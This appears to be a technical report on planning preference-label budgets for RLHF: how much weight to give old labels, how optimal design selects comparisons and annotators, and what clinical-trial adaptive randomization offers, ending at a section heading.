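Pooling all the data worked best, most clearly when training had moved the policy a moderate distance from its starting point. After one round, training the policy too far drove its true score below zero, but after four rounds the score stayed positive with all three training sets. Improvements were small after the third round.

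Much of the advantage of pooling came from size, because by the fourth round the pooled set was four times as large as the latest round alone. At equal size, a sample from all the rounds was only slightly better than the latest round. That result still favours old labels, because by the fourth round most of the sample was old, and replacing fresh comparisons with older ones did no harm.

The experiment's old labels were unusually good for two reasons. The simulated annotator's preferences never changed, and the researchers restarted the policy from the same supervised model in every round of this test. Each new policy therefore began by giving answers like those in the first round's comparisons, which kept the early labels relevant. By contrast, the team's current model may have moved permanently away from last year's answers, and the team's annotators may have changed their standards.

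Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the old reward models instead of the old labels, averaging either the scores from every round's model or the models' parameters. With reward models of 70 million parameters, neither method did much better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores did nearly as well as pooling the data by the fourth round. This could help a team that has an old reward model but has lost the labels it was trained on. A team that still has the labels should generally pool them, at a suitable weight, and train a new model.

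### Discounting labels by age

When labels come from several dates, it seems natural to give the older ones less weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* does this in its version of DPO. If the present is time T, a label from time t gets the weight

γ^(T − t − 1)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With monthly steps and γ = 0.9, last month's labels have a weight of 1 and those from 12 months ago have a weight of 0.31. Multiplying a label's contribution to the training objective by a weight is the same as raising its likelihood to that power, so this is a power prior in which age sets w.

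The team's old labels are all about a year old, so γ only sets one overall weight for them. If the case of one proportion is a guide, a bias of one point would call for a monthly γ of about 0.77, and a bias of five points would call for about 0.58. Choosing γ therefore means making an assumption about bias, and a team that picks a round number such as 0.9 is assuming that the bias is very small.

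In the paper's tests on preferences that didn't change, discounting did about as well as ordinary DPO. Mild discounting may therefore do little harm if the team expects drift and there is none. But all the drift in the experiments was artificial, so they don't show which γ would suit real annotators.

Age is also an imperfect measure of drift. If the guidelines on self-harm changed in June, labels from May are as outdated on that subject as labels from January, while January's labels on coding may still be valid. For sudden changes, *Right Now, Wrong Then* cites two alternatives from the literature on changing rewards, which are using only data from a recent window and restarting the estimate from time to time. A team that knows when its guidelines changed can do better by down-weighting only the affected labels from before that date.

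The best discount also appears to depend on what the labels are used to train. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, trained pairs of small language models to work together on summaries, programs, calls to software tools and travel plans. Over four rounds, they collected 20 comparisons per round and kept the best four. They reduced the weight of data from earlier rounds by a factor λ each round.

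The best λ was above 0.5 on all four tasks when the comparisons were used to train a reward model. It was between 0 and 0.2 on most tasks when they were used to train the policy directly with a version of DPO. The main experiments used 0.8 for the reward model and 0.2 for the DPO version, so by the fourth round, a first-round comparison has a weight of 0.51 for the reward model and 0.008 for the DPO version.

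| Share of the maximum score or success rate (%) | Reward model, no discount | Reward model, λ = 0.8 | DPO version, no discount | DPO version, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 76.0 | 86.3 | 88.7 | 92.9 |
| Programs | 59.7 | 61.0 | 58.5 | 58.8 |
| Tool calls | 14.8 | 22.7 | 15.3 | 15.6 |
| Travel plans | 69.8 | 70.5 | 43.2 | 41.5 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that a reward model needs varied examples, including answers the policy no longer produces, to learn what separates good answers from bad ones. DPO benefits more from a high proportion of good examples. This fits Pan and colleagues' formula, which implies that old preferred answers can be poor targets for a policy even when a reward model can still learn from them.

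The experiment is far too small to show other teams how much to discount old labels. Each training run used about 16 comparisons, and the test sets for programs and travel plans had 16 and 22 tasks. A fixed scoring rule produced the labels, so judgement again did not drift. But the difference between the two methods appeared on most tasks and has a plausible explanation, so a team with old comparisons should be more willing to use them for a reward model than for DPO.

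### What theory says old data can save

Old labels differ from new ones in what they cover as well as in accuracy. The theory of hybrid learning, which combines an existing dataset with new labels, deals mainly with coverage.

*Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes each answer by d features, such as length or politeness, and assumes that the answer's score is a weighted sum of them. Learning what people want then means learning d weights. An old dataset contains plenty of information about some combinations of features and almost none about others. If most old comparisons pair a long answer with a short one and nearly all the answers are equally polite, the data provide a lot of information about the weight on length but little about the weight on politeness. The number of independent combinations that the old data cover poorly is d_hyb.

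With T new labels, their algorithm's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to

√(d × d_hyb / T)

apart from logarithmic factors. With T labels that are all old, or all new, no method can guarantee better in the worst case than a shortfall proportional to

√(d² / T)

The number of new labels needed to reach a given shortfall therefore grows with d × d_hyb instead of d². If there are 100 features and the old data leave 20 combinations poorly covered, the hybrid method needs roughly a fifth as many new labels as a method using no old data. If the old data cover nothing useful, d_hyb equals d and the hybrid method needs just as many new labels, but its guarantee is no worse than without the old data.

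The algorithm is a modified form of DPO:

1. The current policy and a second policy, built from earlier versions, each answer a prompt, and a person labels the pair.
2. The algorithm adds the pair to all the new comparisons so far, and draws a random batch of old ones.
3. It trains the policy on both together, with an extra term that encourages answers unlike those it has already tried.
4. It repeats this with the next prompt.

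Under the theory, the number of old comparisons should be proportional to the number of new labels planned. With too few, the algorithm wastes information, and with too many, it explores too little. For a team buying 8,800 labels, this suggests mixing in a similar number of old ones rather than automatically using all 40,000.

The guarantee doesn't require the old data to contain the best policy's answers. Earlier theory usually required this, and a year-old dataset would rarely qualify. Comparisons of mediocre answers can still show how people value length or accuracy, and this knowledge carries over to better answers. This assumes that a fixed set of features describes both. If the current policy does something new, such as searching the web and citing what it finds, the features in last year's comparisons may not capture it.

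The mathematical result also depends on people's preferences staying the same. Judgement drift is especially harmful to a hybrid method because the algorithm explores little where the old data seem plentiful, so it may never collect the new labels that would reveal a change of opinion. The result is best read as a saving on combinations of features for which the team has already checked that the old labels hold.

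Bose and colleagues tested the method on a small artificial problem with 100 features and 500 possible answers. Methods that used only the 500 old comparisons did poorly. The hybrid method did better than methods that collected only new labels, even when the old comparisons counted towards its total. The test used no language models or human annotators, and the constants in the guarantee are large, so a fivefold saving in theory might be much smaller in practice.

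*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) proposes PSPL, an algorithm closer to the power prior. PSPL turns the old preferences into a prior over what people might want, then draws pairs of possibilities from this prior and finds a good policy for each. People compare the results, their answers update the prior, and the process repeats. Like Bose and colleagues' method, PSPL makes no assumption about the policy that produced the old data.

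PSPL does account for how reliable the old raters were. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025), a dissertation that includes the work, shows that the algorithm's expected shortfall shrinks as the old data identify a near-optimal policy more reliably, which depends on the dataset's size and its raters' competence. Competence can matter as much as size. Under the audit's simple model of annotators, someone who picks the better answer 70% of the time supplies only about 44% as much information per label as someone who does so 80% of the time, because (2 × 0.7 − 1)² is 0.16 and (2 × 0.8 − 1)² is 0.36. Low competence adds noise, which more labels can average out, but even a competent rater who carefully applied last year's guidelines may be biased by today's standards.

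### How exact the answer has to be

The team will never know the old labels' bias precisely, but a rough estimate is enough. For a single proportion again, with 8,800 new labels and a bias of one point, the best weight for the old labels is about 0.06, which gives a typical error of 0.47 points. Half that weight gives 0.49 and twice that weight gives 0.50. The error becomes serious only at the extreme of full weight, which gives 0.85. If the team can estimate the bias to within a factor of about one and a half, choosing a weight from that estimate will add little error.

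Evidence from a different budgeting decision also suggests that a team can miss the best split somewhat without losing much performance. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) divided up to 15,000 training examples between demonstrations, which show a model good answers, and the preference or reward data used afterwards. It tested five splits, from all of one kind to all of the other, on four tasks and on models with up to 14 billion parameters. In most tasks, the splits that scored within 10% of the best covered 55% to 75% of the possible range. This range was generally wider for larger models, and ranges found on small models usually held for large ones, so a team could use a small model to look for a good split before training its main model.

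The 10% tolerance is generous, though. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, DPO brought a model's average to 60.3, so any score above 54.3 would fall within the tolerance, and the starting model already scored 54.1. Wang and colleagues also note that part of the widening is arithmetic, since 10% of a higher score is more points. A split between demonstrations and preferences may also behave differently from a split between old and new labels. Wang and colleagues' results support testing a few widely spaced splits instead of searching for the exact optimum, but they don't show that any split is good enough.

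To choose a weight for its old labels, the team could train reward models on the new and old labels together, with the old ones weighted at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and compare the models on new labels held out of training. If it holds out 600 labels and two models disagree on 15% of them, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so only a gap of three points or more would be clear. If no gap is that large and the team suspects judgement drift in the old labels, a low weight is safer, because a consistent bias can do more damage in training than its effect on accuracy suggests.

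The number of labels to buy depends on the same assumption about bias. Suppose the team wants to estimate the share preferring thorough answers on each of its 50 topics to within three points. Without old data, this would take 13,900 new labels, more than the team can afford. If the old labels have a typical bias of three points, they are worth 10,300 new ones, so the team needs to buy about 3,600, costing $7,200. If the typical bias is five points, they are worth 4,400, and the team needs 9,400 more, slightly above the 8,800 it can afford. The first 3,600 labels are therefore worth buying in either case. They will also improve the team's estimate of the typical bias, and therefore its forecast of what the next batch would add.

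## Choosing which comparisons to send to annotators

Before the team buys its first 3,600 labels, it has to choose which comparisons people will label. Teams commonly generate two answers to each prompt and label that pair, but generating more answers is cheap. If the team's policy writes eight answers to each of the 40,000 old prompts, each prompt has 28 possible pairs, which gives the team about 1.1 million comparisons to choose from. Optimal design provides formulas for picking the most informative ones. Experimental results differ on how much this saves. In some experiments, a few thousand chosen comparisons did better than tens of thousands of random ones, while in others choosing brought no benefit.

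### What one label adds

The formulas start from a simplified reward model, in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of features such as length and politeness. Training has to find the weights. A label depends only on how the two answers differ, so the formulas represent each comparison by

z = features of answer A − features of answer B

If A is two units longer than B and one unit more polite, z is (2, 1). Multiplying each difference by its weight and adding the results gives the difference in scores. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into p, the probability that people prefer A. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply a standard statistical result to this model. One label adds the information

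p(1 − p) zzᵀ

The first part, p(1 − p), is the variance of the label. It is 0.25 when opinion is evenly divided and 0.09 when 90% of people would choose the same answer, so a label that is easy to predict provides little information. Shen and colleagues compare such a label to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner. The second part, zzᵀ, is a table of the differences multiplied by one another. For z = (2, 1) it has the rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), so the label provides four times as much information about the weight on length as about the weight on politeness.

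Always choosing the comparisons closest to 50/50 is a bad rule, because two nearly identical answers are always close to 50/50 and labeling them adds little information. Suppose preferences depend only on length. If two answers differ in length by 0.1 units, a label adds about 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025 units of information. If they differ by 2 units and 90% of people prefer the same one, a label adds 0.09 × 2² = 0.36 units, or 144 times as much.

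When answers differ in a single feature, the most informative comparison is one on which about 92% of people would agree. When they differ in several, a comparison can be informative even if people would split almost evenly, provided some features favor one answer and some favor the other. For example, a label comparing a thorough but rude answer with a terse but polite one shows how much thoroughness people will give up for politeness.

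### From one label to a batch

The information from independent labels adds up. A set of labels therefore has the information matrix

M = sum of p(1 − p) zzᵀ over all the labels

Its inverse, M⁻¹, is approximately the covariance matrix of the estimated weights, so more information means smaller errors. To compare two possible batches, the team has to reduce each matrix to one number. One option is the determinant, det M, which is zero if the labels leave any combination of weights completely unknown. One evenly divided label on z = (2, 1) gives a matrix with rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25), whose determinant is 1 × 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0. Another label on a pair with the same differences doubles every entry but leaves the determinant at zero, because the data still can't show whether people liked the length or the politeness. If the second pair instead differs only in politeness, by two units,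 the determinant rises to 1.

| Criterion | In symbols | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | Maximize det M | The smallest possible region of plausible weights |
| G-optimal | Minimize the largest value of zᵀM⁻¹z | The smallest possible uncertainty about the worst-predicted comparison |
| Trace, or A-optimal | Minimize tr(M⁻¹), the sum of the diagonal entries | The smallest possible average variance of the weights |
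| Weighted trace | Minimize tr(W M⁻¹) | The same, with a matrix W that sets how much each weight matters |

There are far too many possible batches to compare them all, so a program can build one up step by step. Adding a comparison raises the logarithm of the determinant by

log(1 + p(1 − p) × zᵀM⁻¹z)

Here zᵀM⁻¹z is the variance of the predicted difference in scores. It is small for near-duplicates, and also for kinds of difference that earlier labels already cover. For the team, the procedure would be:

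1. Have the current policy write several answers to each prompt.
2. Calculate z for every pair, and estimate p with the current reward model.
3. Add the comparison that raises log det M the most, and update M.
4. Repeat step 3 until the batch is full.
5. Have people label the batch, retrain the reward model and start again.

Because real reward models have no features called "length" or "politeness", Shen and colleagues use the numbers in the model's last layer before the score. The score is a weighted sum of these numbers. They tested eight selection rules on answers from three models with two to eight billion parameters, using an existing reward model in place of annotators. The D-optimal rule produced reward models that ranked new answers more accurately than the other rules did, and its results varied less between runs. Choosing the pairs closest to 50/50 was less efficient. Small batches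 worked better than large ones because the program could update its estimates of p more often.

### Old labels as information already held

In the version that Shen and colleagues call "past-aware", old labels set the starting value of M. This version also did better in their tests than the rules from outside optimal design.

Suppose 39,600 of the team's old comparisons differ mainly in length and the other 400 mainly in how a refusal is worded. For simplicity, assume each comparison differs by one unit in one feature and opinion is evenly divided. Each label then adds 0.25 units of information, so the team already has 9,900 units on length and 100 on refusals. One more label on refusals raises log det M by log(1 + 0.25/100), or about 0.0025, while one more on length raises it by log(1 + 0.25/9,900), or about 0.000025. The increase from the refusal label is about 99 times as large, and the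 D-optimal choice is to use all 3,600 new labels on refusals.

This calculation assumes that the old labels are unbiased. The matrix counts every label on a feature equally, whether or not people would still agree with it. If the team suspects drift, it can multiply the old information by the weight it chose for the old labels. With a weight of 0.06, which suited a bias of one point in the single-proportion example, the old labels count as 2,376 on length and 24 on refusals. The first 2,352 new labels then go to refusals, and the two subjects share the remaining 1,248 equally. Without the discount, the team would buy no new labels on length and, as with a hybrid method, would risk missing a change of opinion.

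*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses past comparisons to influence what the policy writes. The method adds a bonus to DPO that grows with the square root of zᵀV⁻¹z, where V is a matrix of past comparisons like M but without the factor p(1 − p). In the team's example, the bonus for refusals would be about ten times the bonus for length. The bonus discourages the policy from abandoning a kind of answer after only a few unfavourable labels. The method outperformed several earlier exploration methods in tests, but its guarantee also requires preferences to stay the same.

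### Planning the whole purchase in advance

Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, developed Dope, an algorithm that plans all the labeling in advance. It chooses each question's share of the labels to maximize log det M, then draws questions at random in those proportions. It can do this before any labels are collected because it leaves out p(1 − p), the only part of the formula that depends on what people prefer. Planning in advance would suit a team that has to place one large order with a vendor, but leaving out p(1 − p) means that Dope treats one-sided comparisons as just as informative as close ones.

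Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the D-optimal plan, which has the largest determinant, is the same as the G-optimal plan, which has the smallest worst-case variance. This was already known for single measurements, and they extend it to questions with several answers.

They also give an example in which random sampling fails. Of 1,000 questions, 999 provide information about one feature and only the last about another. Of 3,600 random labels, three or four would concern the second feature. Dope would give that question half of the labels, or 1,800. This makes sense if errors on the rare question are as serious as errors on all the others, since the criterion is meant to limit the error on the worst-predicted question. If users almost never ask it, most of those 1,800 labels are wasted.

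### Choosing the annotator as well

Annotators differ in how reliably they pick the better answer, and the same person may be more reliable on cooking than on law. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each annotator a reliability β for each topic. The difference in scores is multiplied by β before it enters the Bradley-Terry formula, and a label then adds the information

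β² p(1 − p) zzᵀ

At each step, their algorithm chooses the combination of comparison and annotator that raises the determinant most.

The most reliable annotator isn't always the most informative. If two answers' scores differ by 2, an annotator with reliability β = 1 picks the better one 88% of the time, and each label provides β² p(1 − p) = 0.105 units of information about the size of the difference. An annotator with β = 2 picks the better one 98% of the time, but each label provides only 0.071 units, because someone who is almost always right would give nearly the same labels if the difference were somewhat larger. The first annotator's occasional mistakes make the size easier to estimate. If the scores differ by only 0.5, the more reliable annotator provides more than three times as much information as the other. A team that knew its annotators' reliability would therefore send close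 comparisons to the most reliable ones and obvious comparisons to the rest.

Liu and colleagues tested this on real people's labels, using 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a public dataset that records who made each judgement. For each method, they trained a reward model on the 5,000 labels it selected, and the model then picked the best of two to four answers to each test question. The table gives the average score people had given the chosen answers, for two batch sizes.

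| What the method chose | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and annotators | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Annotators only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Comparisons only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Nothing (random) | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Choosing only the comparisons did worse than choosing at random, while choosing both comparisons and annotators did best, but by only 0.5 to 1.0 points. Batch size should hardly matter for random selection, yet the random results differ by 0.6 points across batch sizes, which suggests that a good part of these gaps is chance. The researchers also had to estimate each group of annotators' reliability from existing labels. The team could use its 40,000 old labels for this if the vendor recorded who made each one and the same people are still working.

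### Aiming at the final policy

A precise estimate of every weight is more than the team needs, because some weights barely affect what the policy writes. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose comparisons by how close they bring the trained policy to the best possible one. For a policy trained with DPO on n labels, they prove that the shortfall is at most proportional to

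tr(I Σ⁻¹) / n

Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the chosen comparisons. The matrix I measures how strongly each weight affects the best policy's probabilities. The bound is a weighted trace criterion, with I as the importance matrix. There is also a proof that no other training method can reduce the average shortfall below a similar expression, so the upper and lower bounds match apart from constants.

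In the simplest version of the theory, a feature's importance is how much it varies among the policy's answers to the same prompt. Answers to any prompt can vary in length, but refusal wording varies only on prompts the policy might refuse. If those make up 1% of prompts, length could be about 100 times as important. With the old labels weighted at 0.06, a criterion based on this importance assigns about 520 of the 3,600 new labels to refusals, while the D-optimal criterion assigns 2,976.

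The best policy is unknown before training, so Han and colleagues use the starting model in its place. They show that this works if the two are close, and in simulations it did almost as well as using the true best policy. The simulations also tested drawing pairs in proportion to how often the model gives each answer, as ordinary sampling does. This did poorly because the labels kept going to the same few common answers. In one simulation with 12 features, the new criterion's shortfall was 4% to 44% smaller than Dope's.

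The tests on language models are less conclusive. Han and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on half or slightly more of the 160,800 human-labelled comparisons in Anthropic's dataset. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, training on the chosen comparisons produced a higher win rate than training on an arbitrary set of the same size. This shows that the criterion can pick a better half of an existing dataset, but it doesn't show how many labels a team would save when buying new ones. The theory also requires the candidate answers to differ enough. If all eight answers to a prompt are nearly identical, no way of choosing among them will help much.

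*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by changing how the model generates answers. Each training step adjusts a model in the direction that best explains the labels, which may not be the direction that most improves the policy by people's true standards. PILAF blends policies to generate answers for which the two directions agree. It is designed for training in rounds, whereas Han and colleagues' criterion is for the first batch of labels, before any feedback has arrived.

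### Using disagreement between reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models on the same labels, from different random starting points, and label the pairs on which their predictions differ most. Suppose five reward models all give answer A a 50% chance of being preferred. They all predict that people are evenly divided, so another label would change little. If they give it chances of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the average is still 50%, but the existing labels don't determine how likely people are to prefer A. Asghari and colleagues chose pairs in a similar way in the experiment that achieved a tenfold saving at Google DeepMind. The spread between the models' predictions plays the same role as zᵀM⁻¹z, so this approach doesn't need the information matrix. Measuring the spread takes little computation if the reward models share one large network and differ only in small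 final layers.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) objects that uncertainty about a difference in scores often doesn't matter. Suppose the estimated difference is 3, give or take 2, for one pair, and 0.3, give or take 0.8, for another. D-optimal and G-optimal criteria favour the first pair because its range is wider. But the first answer in that pair almost certainly has the higher score, while in the second pair either answer could. Zhao and Jun divide the uncertainty by the size of the estimated difference, which gives 0.67 for the first pair and 2.67 for the second. Their algorithms needed fewer labels than earlier methods on real and artificial data.

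This rule suits a reward model that only has to rank answers. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the difference, so a wide range around 3 can still affect the policy. Annotators may have no settled view about a near-tie, so following the rule could cost a lot of money without ever settling which answer they prefer.

### Large gaps instead of uncertainty

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested several of these rules in the same system and found that the best ones did the opposite of what Zhao and Jun recommend. They had 30 open models answer each of about 60,000 prompts. An ensemble of small reward models estimated each answer's score and its uncertainty, a selection rule picked two answers, and a language model judged which was better. They then trained Tulu 3 8B on the resulting comparisons with DPO, and separately trained a reward model. The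 table shows the improvement over the starting model, in percentage points.

| Which two answers the rule picked | Policy, average of four tests | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| The pair with the most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two that are both likely to be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One likely to be the best and one likely to be the worst | 12.7 | 31.2 |
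| The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| A large Qwen model's answer and a tiny one's, with no judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

With either of the two rules that selected for large gaps, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons trained a better policy than 60,000 random ones. Picking the most uncertain pairs trained a worse policy than random selection did. For the reward model, picking uncertain pairs worked about as well as random selection. The scores differed by less than 2 points on that benchmark, which Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise.

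By the formula for information, large gaps should be a poor choice, because p(1 − p) is only about 0.05 when 95% of judges would pick the same answer. But DPO also uses the comparison as an example of what to write and what to avoid, and a clear contrast seems to make a better example. The best policy, in the last row of the table, supports this explanation. It was trained without labels, because the researchers assumed that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had written a better answer than the 0.6-billion-parameter one. Most of the saving for DPO therefore came from the contrast between the answers, and a team might get much of it without paying annotators.

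Real judgements mattered more for the reward model, where the Qwen shortcut did worst. Choosing pairs with large gaps still helped, but training needed about 40,000 chosen comparisons to match the full set, a saving of around a third. For a team buying human labels to train a reward model, that is a more realistic guide than the sixfold or greater saving for DPO.

### When random selection does as well

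*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from selection. The researchers trained four models with up to seven billion parameters, using DPO on answers the current policy wrote during training. Their selection method first picked the prompts where the policy's answers were least predictable, and then the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's built-in score. They used reward models or versions of GPT-5 to label the pairs, and used the same judge to measure how often the trained model beat its starting point.

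The harmlessness tests covered 12 combinations of three of the models and four judges. Random selection and the selection method each had the higher win rate in six. With the two strongest judges, random selection was ahead in five of six combinations. The largest of those gaps was for Qwen3-1.7B with GPT-5-mini as judge, where random selection reached 85.1% and the selection method 66.4%. Results varied by only about one point between runs, so this gap is very unlikely to be chance.

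The selection method did prevent some failures. When Beaver, a reward model for safety, labelled random pairs for Gemma-2B, the model's accuracy on seven standard tests fell by an average of 9.6 points. With selected pairs, it didn't change. Results varied widely between runs, some of which collapsed completely. In one example, Gemma-2B gave only empty answers, yet Beaver still preferred them to the original model's answers more than 70% of the time. Oh and colleagues say that selection had the strongest stabilizing effect on Gemma-2B, the most fragile of the models. But Llama-3.2-3B showed a similar pattern with the weakest judge, losing 11.5 points with random pairs and 0.9 with selected ones.

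One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model also took 181 seconds instead of 9, about 20 times as long. The extra time matters when a program supplies the labels almost for free. It would matter much less to the team, which would pay $128 for a batch of 64 labels and wait hours for people to finish it.

### Why the results disagree

The selection rule may be the most important difference between these experiments. Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, which isn't an optimal design and doesn't account for what earlier labels have covered. Shen and colleagues separately tested rules similar to each of the two steps in that rule, and both did worse than the D-optimal rule. Oh and colleagues' rule also has no basis for choosing between pairs at the start of training, because the policy is still identical to the starting model and DPO's built-in score is therefore the same for every answer.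 The ensemble in *ActiveUltraFeedback* estimated quality from the judge's labels, so it could recognize a large gap in quality much more reliably.

The candidate answers also differed. Thirty models of very different sizes produce some excellent answers and some terrible ones, so a selection rule has a wide range of quality to choose from. One policy's answers to the same prompt are much more alike. Oh and colleagues suggest that such answers are already so relevant to the policy that random pairs teach it nearly everything it can learn. The team's situation is closer to theirs, because its candidates would all come from one policy. The team could widen the range by including answers from other models, although some well-trained policies learn poorly from answers they would be unlikely to write.

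It also matters whether the labels train a reward model or the policy itself. The evidence for optimal design comes mostly from reward models, while Oh and colleagues trained policies directly. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, choosing pairs by uncertainty hurt the policy but made little difference to the reward model. Asghari and colleagues used uncertain pairs to update a reward model, which then scored new answers for the policy. The policy therefore didn't learn to write from the uncertain pairs themselves, which may be why choosing them helped.

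Few of these studies use human labels, and the large savings all come from experiments with simulated annotators. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with PRISM, choosing comparisons without choosing annotators did worse than random selection. Han and colleagues found a benefit with human labels, but they were selecting half of a large dataset.

The team can test a selection rule on its own data without buying any labels, much as Liu and colleagues and Han and colleagues did. It would hide the labels on the 38,000 old comparisons it used to train the audit's baseline model and let the rule choose 3,600 of them. It would then train one reward model on the chosen comparisons and several more on random sets of the same size, and compare all the models on the 2,000 held-out labels. If two models disagree on 15% of the held-out comparisons, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of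 about 0.9 points, so a gain of two points would be fairly clear.

This test may understate the benefit, because the old dataset offers only one pair per prompt instead of 28. If no rule beats random selection, the team should probably label random pairs. A random sample also lets the team measure the reward model's accuracy without correcting for how the pairs were chosen.

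## Moving the budget between rounds

If the team buys its 3,600 labels in several rounds, it can use the results of each round to decide how to divide the next, for example by moving some labels from small talk to coding. Trial statisticians have argued about a similar approach, response-adaptive randomization, since 1933, but their rules need some changes before they suit preference labels.

### Three rules from clinical trials

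Play-the-winner, proposed in 1952, is the simplest rule. If a treatment succeeds, the next patient gets it too, and if it fails, the next patient gets the other one. Doctors can predict these assignments, which might influence whom they enrol. A version from 1978 therefore chooses each patient's treatment by drawing a ball from an urn that starts with equal numbers of balls for the two treatments. After a success, the statistician adds a ball for the same treatment, and after a failure, a ball for the other one.

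Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, assigns each treatment with a probability equal to its chance of being the better one, given the results so far. Suppose treatment A has cured 8 of 20 patients and treatment B 12 of 20. If both looked equally promising at the start, B now has about a 90% chance of being better, so the next patient gets B with that probability. This is a strong reaction to a lead of four patients. A milder version takes the square roots of the two probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which gives the next patient about a 75% chance of getting B.

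Neyman allocation aims to measure the difference between treatments as precisely as possible. It assigns patients in proportion to the standard deviation of each treatment's results:

share of patients on A = s_A / (s_A + s_B), where s = √(p × (1 − p))

Here p is a treatment's success rate. If A cures 50% of patients and B cures 90%, the standard deviations of their outcomes are 0.5 and 0.3, so 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) = 62.5% of patients should get A. More patients get the worse treatment because its results vary more, which means it takes more patients to estimate its success rate precisely.

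### The ECMO trial

The standard cautionary example for these methods is a trial of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a modified heart-lung machine takes over from a newborn's failing lungs. Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues ran the trial at the University of Michigan and reported it in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (1985). They expected most babies to survive with ECMO and most to die without it, and they were reluctant to withhold it from half of them. They therefore used the urn rule, starting with one ball for each treatment.

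The first baby got ECMO and survived, and the second got conventional treatment and died. The urn then held three ECMO balls and one conventional ball, and every later draw was for ECMO. The trial reached its stopping rule after ten babies, and two more received ECMO without a draw. All eleven babies who received ECMO survived.

One control patient is too few for a comparison. If one of the 12 babies would have died under either treatment, a control picked at random would have had a 1 in 12 chance of being that baby. Bartlett and colleagues therefore relied on earlier patients at their hospital who had met the same criteria, more than 90% of whom had died.

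A later trial at Harvard showed the risk of relying on records of past patients. According to slides on the website of the NIH, the US medical research agency, those records suggested that 85% of eligible babies would die, and the trial assigned babies evenly until one group had four deaths. Six of the ten babies on conventional treatment survived, as did all nine on ECMO. ECMO still looked better, but by much less than the old records implied.

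A split as lopsided as Michigan's was fairly likely. If every baby on ECMO survives and every control dies, an urn that starts with one ball of each type assigns at most one of ten babies to the control group 36% of the time. Starting with three balls of each type lowers this to 13%. Bartlett and colleagues wrote that starting with two or three pairs of balls would have been better.

### The case for the method

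Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, object that critics still cite the ECMO trial as evidence against a large family of methods, though it tested only one of them. They simulated trials of 200 patients in which one treatment worked 25% of the time and the other 35%.

| Rule | Average extra patients on the better treatment | Chance that the worse treatment gets over 20 more patients | Average successes |
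|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 6.9% | 60 |
| Urn | 14 | 1.1% | 61 |
| Thompson sampling | 95 | 13.7% | 65 |
| Thompson sampling, milder version | 74 | 8.5% | 64 |

Thompson sampling led to the most cures on average, but after a run of bad luck it sometimes kept assigning more patients to the worse treatment. The urn rule carried less of this risk than a fair coin, but it led to barely more cures. Robertson and colleagues also cite simulations of trials with three treatments, where a rule designed to preserve statistical power raised the chance of detecting a real difference by two to four percentage points.

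They neither recommend nor reject the method in general, but advise deciding what the trial is for and then picking a rule to suit. The team has no patients to protect and wants to learn as much as it can from a fixed budget, so rules designed for precision fit its needs better than rules designed to cure patients during the trial.

### Putting labels in place of patients

Instead of prompt categories, the team could treat sources of answers (such as the current policy and an outside model) or groups of annotators (such as crowdworkers and specialists) as the treatments. In each case, the "response" is how much the reward model learned from the labels.

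The benefit of new labels is hard to measure. A clinical trial records an outcome for each patient, but the effect of a single label is too small to detect. The team would have to retrain the reward model on a whole batch and check how much its accuracy improved. If 300 new coding labels change the model's choice on 10% of 200 held-out coding comparisons, the change in accuracy has a standard error of 2.2 points, so a real improvement of one or two points would be hard to distinguish from noise.

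Labels on a topic also have diminishing returns, unlike a drug, which doesn't become less effective because many patients have already taken it. Going from 100 labels to 200 cuts the typical error of an estimated share from 5.0 points to 3.5, while going from 900 to 1,000 cuts it from 1.7 to 1.6. Play-the-winner would keep sending labels to the category that had just improved, where more labels might help little. The team should instead estimate how much the next labels would add.

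The most serious difference is that each round's labels change the policy. Suppose the first round's coding labels improve the policy's code. In the next round, the two answers in each comparison are closer in quality, so the reward model agrees with fewer labels, and the team might conclude that the coding labels failed.

Methods for dividing an experiment among subgroups usually assume that results arrive without delay and that the underlying distributions don't shift over time, but labelling breaks both assumptions. Wei, Ma and Wang (2023) make them in *Adaptive Experiments Toward Learning Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, which develops a method for finding the subgroup that benefits most from a treatment.

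### Why Neyman allocation saves so little

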